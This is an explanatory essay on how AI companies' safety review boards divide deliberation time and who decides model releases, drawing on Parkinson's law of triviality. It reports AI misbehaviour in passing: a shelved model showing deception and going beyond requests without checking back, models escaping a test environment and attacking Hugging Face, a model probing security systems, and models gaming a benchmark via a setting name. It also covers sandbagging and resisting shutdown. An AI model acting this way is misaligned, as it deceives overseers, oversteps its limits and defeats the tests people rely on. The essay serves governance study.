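# How AI safety review boards divide their deliberation time, and where it goes wrong

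## What a safety review board does, and what it means to misspend its time

An AI safety review board examines the evidence on an AI model's dangers and recommends or decides whether a company may release or use the model. The companies that build the most capable models mostly run these reviews themselves, under policies they wrote. Board members seldom test the models themselves. They read and discuss reports from colleagues who did, then reach a conclusion, often with a launch date already set.

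A release review is the whole process from testing a model to deciding whether to release, restrict, delay or drop it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps the company follows. Staff first run automated tests on the model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have become dangerous in some respect. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report, with notes on how to interpret them, and send it to an internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The SAG then decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, which is a preset level of dangerous ability at which company policy requires stronger safeguards. One such threshold is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. If the scores don't settle the question, the SAG can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies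 or attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways severe harm could occur, match each to the safeguards against it, and estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. The reviewers can recommend release, ask for better evidence that the safeguards work, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose further ones or narrower conditions of release. The company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) commits the company not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures bring the risk down.

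A board therefore faces two questions: how dangerous the model could be, and whether the remaining danger is acceptable. Test scores alone aren't enough to answer either, so the board has to weigh the evidence and its limits. The automated tests measure proxies for a dangerous ability, and OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound because users may later find better ways to elicit them. The company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out.

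A recent example of what can come up at this stage is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. Both complaints concern the model's behavior more than its capabilities. The 2025 framework has no capability threshold for deception as such. Deception is mainly relevant to the second question, because a company can argue that a model is safe on the grounds that it has shown very few signs of deceiving or scheming.

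Release is also no longer the only time such judgements are made. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company halted one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened monitoring and security. The company also announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment.

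### Three terms for describing a discussion

No AI company is known to have published a transcript of a safety review board meeting, so outsiders can't say how boards spend their time. They can still specify exactly what they would look for in a transcript.

An issue that the board ought to consider is covered if it comes up at all. A meeting's coverage is the fraction of such issues that come up, so a board that raises eight of the ten issues it should have raised has a coverage of 80%. An issue's attention share is the fraction of discussion time spent on it, or *t*/*T* if the board spends *t* of its *T* minutes on that issue. A board can cover an issue with a single sentence while giving it almost no attention share.

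A legible issue is one that is easy to state, measure and have an opinion on, whatever its importance. Whether a test score crosses a set threshold is a legible issue. A suspicion that the model behaved well because it recognised the test is much less legible, although it may affect every score in the report.

### Parkinson's finance committee

Complaints about how committees use their time usually go back to a chapter of *Parkinson's Law* (1957), by the British naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson. He proposed a "Law of Triviality", under which the time a committee spends on an item is inversely proportional to the money involved, and illustrated it with a scene about a finance committee of eleven.

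Item nine on the agenda is a $10,000,000 atomic reactor. Four members, including the chairman, do not know what a reactor is, and three more do not know what it is for. Of the other four, only two have any idea what one should cost. One of them, Mr Isaacson, grumbles about the choice of contractors. The chairman replies that the committee has already paid for advice and would have to pay again for more, and Isaacson asks the secretary to minute his remark. The other, Mr Brickworth, distrusts such a round figure, wonders why so much of it is for "contingencies", and suspects that one of the consultants has been involved in a lawsuit. But he would have to start by explaining what a reactor is, and nobody present would admit to needing the explanation. He makes no comment, and the committee approves the contract after two and a half minutes.

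Item ten is a $2,350 bicycle shed for the clerical staff. One member thinks the aluminium roof is extravagant, another wants galvanised iron, and a third doubts that the staff deserve a shed. They talk for forty-five minutes and may save $300. Item eleven is the coffee at another committee's meetings, which costs $57 a year. They debate it for an hour and a quarter, then ask for more information. If the meeting had covered only these three items, its time would have been divided as follows.

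| Item | Sum | Minutes | Attention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic reactor | $10,000,000 | 2½ | 2% |
| Bicycle shed | $2,350 | 45 | 37% |
| Coffee | $57 a year | 75 | 61% |

Parkinson was writing satire and had no data. The chapter mocks academic research throughout, and even invents a Dr Guggenheim who is chased out of a conference for his rival theory about the order of the agenda. For British readers, Parkinson changed the shed to £350 and the coffee to £21 but left the discussion times the same. His figures also don't fit his law. If time were inversely proportional to money, and the reactor took two and a half minutes, the shed would have taken about 177 hours and the coffee about ten months. Parkinson also supposed that below a certain sum, his "point of vanishing interest", members would find an item too trivial to discuss and pass it as fast as the reactor. He advised a treasurer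 with an awkward bill of $62.80 to split it into two small ones. Parkinson suggests that committees talk less about items that cost more, and guesses at the reason, but whether real committees behave this way was left to later experiments.

Parkinson's guess at the reason has held up better than his law. He thought members speak about what they understand. Two people in the room could have said something useful about the reactor, nearly everyone could picture a shed, and everyone knew about coffee. He added that some members who had been silent on the reactor worried they weren't contributing enough, so they wanted to speak about the shed. The member who knew most about the reactor also kept quiet, because speaking would have exposed the others' ignorance. When that happens, a committee loses information as well as time, and it would lose the information even if there were no shed on the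 agenda.

### Three failures that often go under one name

Software developers call the habit "bikeshedding", a term the programmer Poul-Henning Kamp popularized in 1999, according to Wikipedia's *Law of triviality*. People tend to use the word for three separate failures without distinguishing them, and all three occur in Parkinson's story. The committee spends too long on a small issue, the shed, and too little time on a large one, the reactor. It never discusses a third issue, the money set aside for contingencies.

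In the story, spending too long on the shed and too little time on the reactor are separate mistakes. The committee had finished with the reactor before anyone mentioned the shed, so a shorter discussion of the shed would have ended the meeting early without changing the decision on the reactor contract. Small issues crowd out large ones only when time is short and the small ones come first. That may well happen in a release review close to a launch date, but it has to be shown case by case.

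Too little time is also harder to diagnose than too much, because a short discussion can be the right one. The reactor came with a subcommittee's report and a professor's approval of the design, and members who had read the report and had good reason to trust the approval might sensibly have passed it in a few minutes. A discussion is too short if more talk could have changed the decision or the conditions on it. Parkinson's committee fails that test because Brickworth kept quiet about questions that could have changed the contract. An AI board whose members have spent a week with the reports might discuss a grave danger for ten minutes and still pass the test.

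More time does not by itself help with an issue that nobody raises. Brickworth could have stayed silent even if the discussion had lasted an hour instead of two minutes. If the chairman had asked each member for one doubt, the contingency fund might have come up within seconds, and the reactor's attention share would hardly have changed. An observer would also detect the failures differently. Anyone with a recording and a stopwatch can calculate attention shares, but to notice a missing issue, the observer needs a list of what the board should have considered, drawn up independently of the discussion.

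### A legible issue need not be a trivial one

Parkinson ranked his items by money, but later retellings often rank them by importance. *Why We Focus on Trivial Things*, an essay on the decision-making website Farnam Street, says that the time an organisation spends on an issue is inversely related to its "actual importance". The substitution is easy to miss because the shed is cheap, simple and unimportant, and the story doesn't show which of these makes people discuss it. Parkinson's own explanation is that people discuss the shed because it is simple enough to picture.

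In a release review, an issue can be simple and still be important. OpenAI tracks a danger under its framework only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to harm, and the company must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be new, meaning that existing tools could not already cause it, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. A danger that meets all five criteria is both easy to understand and grave. In September 2026, for example, the company concluded that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this meant the model could find "previously unknown security flaws" and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems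 without a person guiding each step. A board that spent most of an afternoon on that finding would not have been spending it on a trivial matter.

Dangers that can't be measured well can also be grave. OpenAI keeps a second list, of "research categories", partly for abilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. The list includes sandbagging, where a model performs differently in tests than in real use, and undermining safeguards, which includes deceiving or colluding with the systems that oversee it. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation, such as election interference, as still exploratory, and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. On an issue like that, a board meeting before release will have little written material to discuss.

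A board could spend nearly all of its meeting on serious, well-measured dangers and still misspend it, if an equally serious danger without a test score got five minutes or none. Favoring measured dangers is partly justified, because discussion can change the decision where evidence exists, whereas an hour on a danger that nobody knows how to measure may resolve nothing. Whether a given board misspent its time depends on what its members could have learned about the unmeasured danger, or what conditions they could have set, in the time they spent on the measured ones.

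### Research ethics boards and FDA panels as evidence

Because AI boards deliberate in private, most of the evidence on how such groups work comes from two older kinds of committee in the United States. An institutional review board (IRB), usually run by a university or hospital, must approve research on human subjects before it begins, and can demand changes or refuse. A Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committee is a panel of outside experts that discusses a drug or device in public and votes on advice that the agency need not follow. Both do work that resembles an AI release review in the ways that affect how they spend their time. People with different expertise read a long technical file that others prepared, weigh possible harm against benefit under uncertainty, and have a few hours to reach a yes, a no or a set of conditions. Researchers have recorded IRB meetings, and the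 FDA publishes transcripts of its panels' meetings.

The comparison is limited because these bodies have different authority. Federal rules bar the research they cover from starting without an IRB's approval or a formal exemption. An FDA panel only advises. A company's safety board usually advises too, but it advises the people who own the product. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, but the company still decides whether to release the model.

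The boards also differ in membership. FDA panels consist of outsiders. IRBs are closer to a company's own review board because many of their members work for the institution that wants the research done, although federal rules require at least one member with no other tie to the institution and at least one whose main concerns are not scientific. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows but does not require it to seek independent opinions on the evidence. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, began independent evaluations of the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring in November 2026. Such assessors can examine the evidence closely without having a vote on the release.

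Publicity probably affects what people say. An FDA panelist knows that investors and journalists will read the transcript, and may be more guarded, or more inclined to perform, than an engineer in a closed room. IRBs normally meet in private, so they are the better guide here, although the members knew they were being recorded. OpenAI keeps internal records of its reviewers' decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, but for each release it publishes only an account of the tests and the reasons for the decision, with sensitive parts removed where it sees the need.

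The last difference is that a safety board's cases are harder to compare. An IRB applies the same written criteria to study after study, and FDA panels consider the same kinds of question about each drug, so researchers can compare many meetings and ask what changed when the procedure did. An AI company releases a handful of major models a year, each with new abilities, and may rewrite its policy between releases. Even with full transcripts, it would be hard to tell whether a board spent more time on deception in the autumn than in the spring because its procedure had improved or because the model was more deceptive.

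## Who sits on AI release reviews and who decides

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a model, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises. The rules are in Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI last updated in April 2025. The company promised a revision in August 2026, but none has appeared. When OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The newer framework refers readers to Appendix B for who decides.

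### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

The SAG consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms and leadership can reappoint them, which OpenAI hopes will preserve experience while bringing in fresh perspectives. A member who wants to stay longer than a year therefore needs the approval of the person the group advises. The framework doesn't specify the number of members or a quorum.

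The SAG approves OpenAI's threat models, which are accounts of how an AI ability could lead to severe harm. It also decides whether an ambiguous case, such as an update to an existing model, needs a review. But it can only recommend to leadership whether to release a model, and give its reasons. OpenAI also wants the group to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

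If the group has to settle on a position, the chair makes the final decision. Appendix B doesn't require a vote, and the chair doesn't have to tell leadership who disagreed or why, so a chief executive could receive a confident recommendation from an evenly divided group.

Leadership can also decide without the SAG taking part, because under Appendix B the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", the US Senate term for a minority holding up a bill by refusing to end debate. The SAG is advisory, and it cannot delay a decision either, because OpenAI's chief executive does not have to wait for its advice. If the group wanted another month to test a model due out on Tuesday, leadership could still release it on schedule. OpenAI's policy would still forbid the release if the safeguards were inadequate, but leadership would judge whether they were adequate without the group's finished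 assessment.

OpenAI's board of directors can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. But the framework does not require leadership to notify the committee or get its approval before a release, so a reversal could come after the public has the model. The delay would matter less for a model on OpenAI's own servers, which the company can withdraw, than for one whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) people have downloaded.

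The Frontier Governance Framework does not change who makes the release decision. When OpenAI justifies a model's remaining risks in writing, it commits to stating the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasoning. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU, oversees these risks for the purposes of EU rules. Important changes to the framework go to that board and to the Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI publishes a log of them within 30 days.

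OpenAI gives unresolved doubt more weight during training than in a release review. Under monitoring rules it described in August 2026, an alarm about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In a release review, unresolved doubt within the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) doesn't stop the release unless the chief executive or the board shares it.

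### The dispute over the preparedness team

The SAG relies on other staff for its evidence. OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The Next Web repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), then on 18 August added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain. The Next Web conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before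 publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

Neither account disputes that OpenAI gave responsibility for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff within existing teams. No one appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run preparedness since February, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. The accounts disagree about whether what remains still counts as a team.

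The Next Web sets out the case for a single central team and for specialists who work beside the engineers. A central team sees all the evidence on a model, and regulators, reporters and employees know whom to hold responsible. But it can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on, and specialists who work beside the engineers are closer to the models they assess.

Splitting the work by subject could affect what a review board covers. Each of OpenAI's three named areas, the ones for which its framework sets capability thresholds, now has a senior person with a reason to bring it before the SAG. Deception falls outside all three, so someone else has to raise it. Someone apparently did, since Jain cited deception in September when explaining why GPT-6.1 Astra would not be released.

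The timing doesn't show that the reorganisation weakened the reviews either. On 7 August, about a week after the reported breakup, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cyber abilities and delayed parts of the model's development. The Next Web notes that the company has not said who made the decision, so outsiders can't tell whether it was made by the people who had worked on preparedness.

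### Anthropic's officer, board and Trust

Anthropic gives one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of making sure the company follows its safety policy. The 2025 version of that policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, committed the company to keeping the post. Under that version, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether to release it. They shared the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Anthropic set up the Trust as a separate body with five trustees who have no financial interest in the company, and planned for it to elect a majority of the board within four years.

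Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by 8 July, when version 3.4 took effect. The rewritten policy relies on Risk Reports, in which the company estimates the risk from all its deployed models and explains its decision to proceed. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the board and the Trust must approve a report if that decision rests partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger that Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already pose.

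It makes sense to require more approval when a company justifies a release by its marginal risk, because the company can always point to a competitor's model and argue that its own adds little risk. If every company argued this way, they could all release models that none would have released alone. OpenAI allows a similar argument if it confirms that a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then announce that it is adjusting its requirements, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more protective than the competitor. But Appendix B still leaves that decision with the chief executive.

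In April 2026 Anthropic changed its policy to let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the company's choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026, policy history). Anthropic must also brief the trustees regularly. These changes could make the trustees better informed before they use their influence over the board, but none of them lets the Trust stop a release.

Some people doubted from early on that the Trust would restrain the company, including one reader of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, who predicted that it would not be a meaningful check in practice. The reader argued that the Trust added little to what the law already allowed. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit, so on this view its board could already dismiss the chief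 executive on public-interest grounds and win in court. The objection is weaker against the April changes, because directors who have seen only management's evidence can make little use of their legal freedom to act.

The 2026 rewrite also changed what the company promises to do when a danger appears. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of assessments by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, urges Anthropic to reverse what it calls a "walk-back on pause commitments" in version 3.0. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. This gives an internal reviewer less leverage than a duty to pause would, because the reviewer has to persuade management instead of pointing to a rule.

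Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI model, of its misalignment assessment. Claude may catch errors that people miss, but it is hardly independent, because the assessment is about Claude models.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies with capability thresholds, so each of them needs someone to decide whether a model has crossed one. In the frameworks that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta published in February 2025, the people who made that decision were all insiders.

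If a model had reached a threshold, Google DeepMind would put it on general release only after a corporate governance body had accepted its safety case, a written argument that the risks were acceptable. Microsoft staff sent their assessments and a recommendation to the executives in charge of the company's AI governance programme, who made the final decision or delegated it. At Meta, a leadership team advised by reviewers from several disciplines could approve a release, ask for more testing or require further safeguards.

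The table compares the five companies. The last three rows describe the February 2025 frameworks, which may no longer match current practice. Anthropic alone put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. A model card is a short public account of a model and its tests.

| Company | Who appoints reviewers | Who decides | Who can block | Outsiders | What the company records | What it publishes |
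|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive; board, by reversing the decision | No seats; the SAG may seek opinions | Reports to the SAG, its decision and reasons, justification for accepting risk | Test results and reasons for release, with redactions |
| Anthropic | No public rule known | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | Either of them (2025 policy); board and Trust if the case rests on marginal risk | Trustees; outside reviewers of some Risk Reports | Full Risk Reports | Redacted Risk Reports, log of policy changes |
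| Google DeepMind | No public rule known | Corporate governance body | The same body | No seats specified | Safety case | Model cards |
| Microsoft | No public rule known | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | The same executives | No seats specified | Assessments and recommendation | Model cards |
| Meta | No public rule known | Leadership team | The same team | No seats specified | Risk assessment | Model cards |

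### Should the reviewers have a veto?

The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the SAG. The main argument for this is that a chief executive answers for revenue and launch dates as well as safety, and reviewers will often find safeguards inadequate just when a launch has become expensive to postpone. With a veto, reviewers would not have to persuade the chief executive.

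One argument for keeping the group advisory is that someone has to weigh considerations outside its remit and take responsibility for the decision. For example, Astra's cyber abilities could help people defend computer networks as well as attack them. A group with a veto could also block a release just by failing to agree. That is presumably why the filibuster clause exists, although OpenAI doesn't explain it.

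Delaying a release isn't always safer. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built tests that tempted models to attack surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. With its usual safeguards off, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. Delaying Astra would have left people using a model that behaved worse in this respect. But Astra was also much better at finding and exploiting security flaws, so any misbehavior the tests missed could have done more damage.

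Removing the override would also change less than it seems to. The chair makes the SAG's final decisions, so the veto would belong to one employee whom the chief executive appoints and can decline to reappoint. A chief executive who could no longer override the SAG would have more reason to pick a compliant chair. For the veto to be much of a constraint, the company would also have to let the board appoint the chair or protect the chair's tenure.

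A smaller change might get much of the benefit. The chief executive could keep the power to override the SAG, but have to send the board's safety committee a written explanation before the release. The committee would then have time to reverse the decision, though a board might rarely want to overrule a chief executive days before a launch.

### Insiders and outsiders

Employees know things about a model that are hard to learn from a report, such as which tests gave odd results and had to be rerun. They can see material that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to circulate, and meet at short notice. But they work with the people whose model they are judging. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Next Web, so employees who hold stock may have a personal interest in a successful launch.

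OpenAI consults outsiders without giving them a seat. In December 2025 it also planned a Frontier Risk Council, which Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, described as an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners who would work closely with the company's teams. They could greatly improve the review of cyber risks. But cybersecurity is already among the best-measured dangers, and a council of security specialists is not well placed to notice if the SAG has neglected a different one.

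It also matters who chooses the outsiders, and when. At OpenAI, a SAG that was already confident in its conclusion could skip consulting them. Anthropic picks its own external reviewers, but the Trust must approve them, which makes it harder to choose friendly ones. The Trust can also ask for a review that management didn't want. But a Risk Report covers models already in use, so a review of it may arrive too late to affect a particular release.

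### One decider or a vote

None of the five companies appears to require its reviewers to vote. One argument for having a single person decide is that a chief executive who signs off on a release can't later blame a committee. Another is that one person can give more weight to the best-informed reviewer, whereas in a vote, four colleagues who know little biology can outvote the only biologist.

A vote is useful because it makes every member take a position. Without one, a member with a vague worry can stay silent, and the chair can mistake the silence for agreement. A vote count of six to five also shows the chief executive how closely the members were split, which a summary might leave out.

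A company could have review board members vote and let the chief executive make the final decision after seeing the result, much as FDA panels vote and the agency decides. Anthropic's 2025 arrangement instead required two people to agree, so either could stop a release, but both were employees and one reported to the other.

### What the companies record and publish

None of the five companies appears to publish the minutes or votes from its release reviews, or how long the reviews took. OpenAI's rules on internal records do not mention minutes or votes, so the company may not keep them.

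OpenAI's announcement about Astra on 1 September 2026 gives detailed test results but does not identify who judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It concluded, "we believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The announcement does not mention the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so readers cannot tell from it whether the company's own advisers agreed with the release.

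Anthropic writes at length about its reasoning but says less about its procedures. The misalignment chapter of its August 2026 Risk Report is more than sixty pages long, and about one page describes the review that takes place before staff start using a new model internally. The company has disclosed some procedural failures. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, replaced some of the tests named in its policy, and run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these failures had posed a minimal risk at most. In March 2026 it published a policy that gives employees an informal way to ask whether something might break the rules.

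In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that it should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It was still working on a framework for this. Such a document would show the argument for going ahead, but it would show how long reviewers spent on each part, or who was unconvinced, only if the company asked for that as well.

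Companies have good reason to withhold some of the evidence, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could be dangerous. That reason does not apply to a meeting's length or attendance. Members may be less frank if they expect the public to learn how they voted, but a company could avoid most of that problem by publishing the vote count without names.

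## Choosing what goes before the board

Long before its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) meets, OpenAI settles much of what the group will discuss by deciding which dangers to track, which tests to run for each, and what score should count as a warning. The SAG does approve the threat models and can ask for more evidence. But if staff don't test for a danger, the reports members read will probably contain little about it, and it may come up only if a member thinks of it.

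The 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, each with two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well.

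### GPT-6 Astra's route to the SAG

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a system card, a document that reports a model's safety tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how the written procedure worked in practice.

A model goes through the procedure if it has a plausible chance of crossing a threshold and no existing Safeguards Report covers the risk. Astra qualified because it was a major new model. An update that made a model more deceptive but no more capable might not qualify, unless the SAG ruled that it did.

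Staff set the indicative thresholds before testing. In biology, they did this mostly by giving the same questions to human experts. The table shows the four tests for the High threshold in biology. The last column counts every refusal as a correct answer, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
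|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge of weapon-related lab work | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds with refusals counted as successes, and two without this adjustment. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the tests Astra passed, because models now score so high that the tests may no longer be informative. The company treated Astra as High as a precaution, and noted that laboratory studies might change this conclusion. Counting refusals as successes was the cautious choice, but a SAG member who heard only that Astra had passed three tests out of four would not know that the count depended on the adjustment.

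The Critical threshold in biology involved more guesswork. OpenAI used four tests, three of them new, and wrote that setting an indicative threshold was difficult for each new one. It chose preliminary figures after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short on all four, but it came fairly close on the older test, in which a model predicts how well altered virus shells will package their contents. It scored 0.528 against a preliminary threshold of 0.600. If staff had set that threshold at 0.500, the SAG would have had a Critical-level warning to discuss.

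OpenAI also retired two earlier tests. In one, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. Some interim versions of the model worked out that only one was correct because the name of a software setting included "single_true".

OpenAI used more than benchmark scores to assess Astra's cybersecurity capabilities. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in the model's training data, so it built a version with more recent ones. Experts also supervised Astra, without giving it ideas, while it attacked a well-protected browser. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack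 to the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It rated Astra below High in self-improvement, although the model solved 78% of a set of real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix.

Staff compile results like these in the Capabilities Report. If none of the automated tests reaches its indicative threshold, the SAG may recommend no further action.

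If the model has crossed a threshold, staff next prepare the Safeguards Report. For each safeguard, they choose how to measure its effectiveness and what result it must achieve. They consider both malicious users and a model that causes harm on its own. Astra's cyber scenarios included a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and a break-in to international financial systems costing billions of dollars. Staff must also list any notable limitations of the evidence, so they can record doubts that have no score. The SAG drew on the full internal version of Astra's report for its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership.

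The SAG had less guidance for reviewing Astra than OpenAI had planned. The 2025 framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model would need. It called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified them, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized this gap and how little the framework says about the tests themselves. OpenAI released Astra under the 2025 version and described the safeguards it had added at length, but the framework had no Critical standard for the SAG to compare them with.

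### What the five criteria filter out

OpenAI tracks a danger in this way only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

A danger counts as plausible only if an identifiable chain of causes leads from the AI's ability to the harm. This excludes vague forebodings, but also real dangers that nobody has thought through yet. "Net new" means new relative to tools available in about 2021, but a familiar kind of harm still counts if AI makes it possible on a new scale, for a new kind of attacker or at a new cost. The last criterion excludes harms that build up slowly while people still have feasible ways to repair them.

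OpenAI set a high bar for severity because it wants the worst risks to get "attention commensurate with their magnitude". This goal is a good reason to have a severity criterion, and it is close to the opposite of Parkinson's law of triviality, the tendency of groups to spend disproportionate time on trivial matters.

Four of OpenAI's five criteria describe the danger itself, but the fifth, measurability, describes the state of the company's testing. A danger is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt tests of ability that closely track the potential for severe harm. A danger could therefore fail the criterion one month and pass the next because someone had designed a good test, without becoming any more dangerous. It could also fail for years because nobody had funded the research. The measurability criterion thus directs a board's attention to dangers that can be tested for, rather than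 to grave ones as the severity criterion does.

OpenAI's research categories cover abilities that don't meet all five of its criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* therefore slightly overstates the rule when it reports that an ability counts as "risk-relevant" only if it meets all five.

### The dangers outside full tracking

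Until 2025, OpenAI tracked a single category called Model Autonomy, which it then split into three. It kept tracking one part, self-improvement, but moved the other two, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, to the research list because it thought its accounts of how they would cause harm were not mature enough. It also moved nuclear and radiological dangers to that list, partly because fully studying nuclear weapons development requires access to classified information.

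OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. The measurability criterion therefore does not explain the removal. Under other policies, the company still bans using its products for political campaigning and investigates influence operations.

| Ability | What it means | Response listed in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | A safeguards report on misalignment, if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category |
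| Sandbagging | Performing differently in safety tests than in real use | Tests that overcome it, or a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources | Move it to the tracked list |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving overseers, colluding with them or sabotaging controls | Safeguards that hold up against it, if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category |
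| Nuclear and radiological | Helping someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon | Stronger safeguards, in consultation with the US government |
| Persuasion | Manipulating people's views | None; OpenAI handles it outside the framework |

These responses are weaker than they look, because OpenAI calls them "potential" responses, but they can still matter a good deal in a release review. Astra was rated High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity, so on a plain reading both conditional responses applied to it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that only cybersecurity triggers safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). That is true of the responses OpenAI attaches to the tracked categories. The research list extends such safeguards to any model rated High in any category, but only as a potential response.

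Making these responses depend on a High finding makes some sense if the tests have measured the model's abilities correctly, because a deceptive model that can't do anything very dangerous is unlikely to kill thousands of people. But a model that sandbags could score below High in every category, and its low scores might then end the review before anyone had to write about deception.

The SAG does hear about the research categories through OpenAI's periodic reviews of the latest findings on each, and it considers whether to recommend changes to company practice or to the framework. The framework sets no interval for these reviews and doesn't tie them to releases, so a member could read a worrying account of sandbagging in March and then decide on a model in June without anyone connecting the two.

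### Risks that the law puts on the list

OpenAI's May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework covers four risks: cyber offense, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It classes harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That financial threshold is less than a hundredth of the one in the Preparedness Framework.

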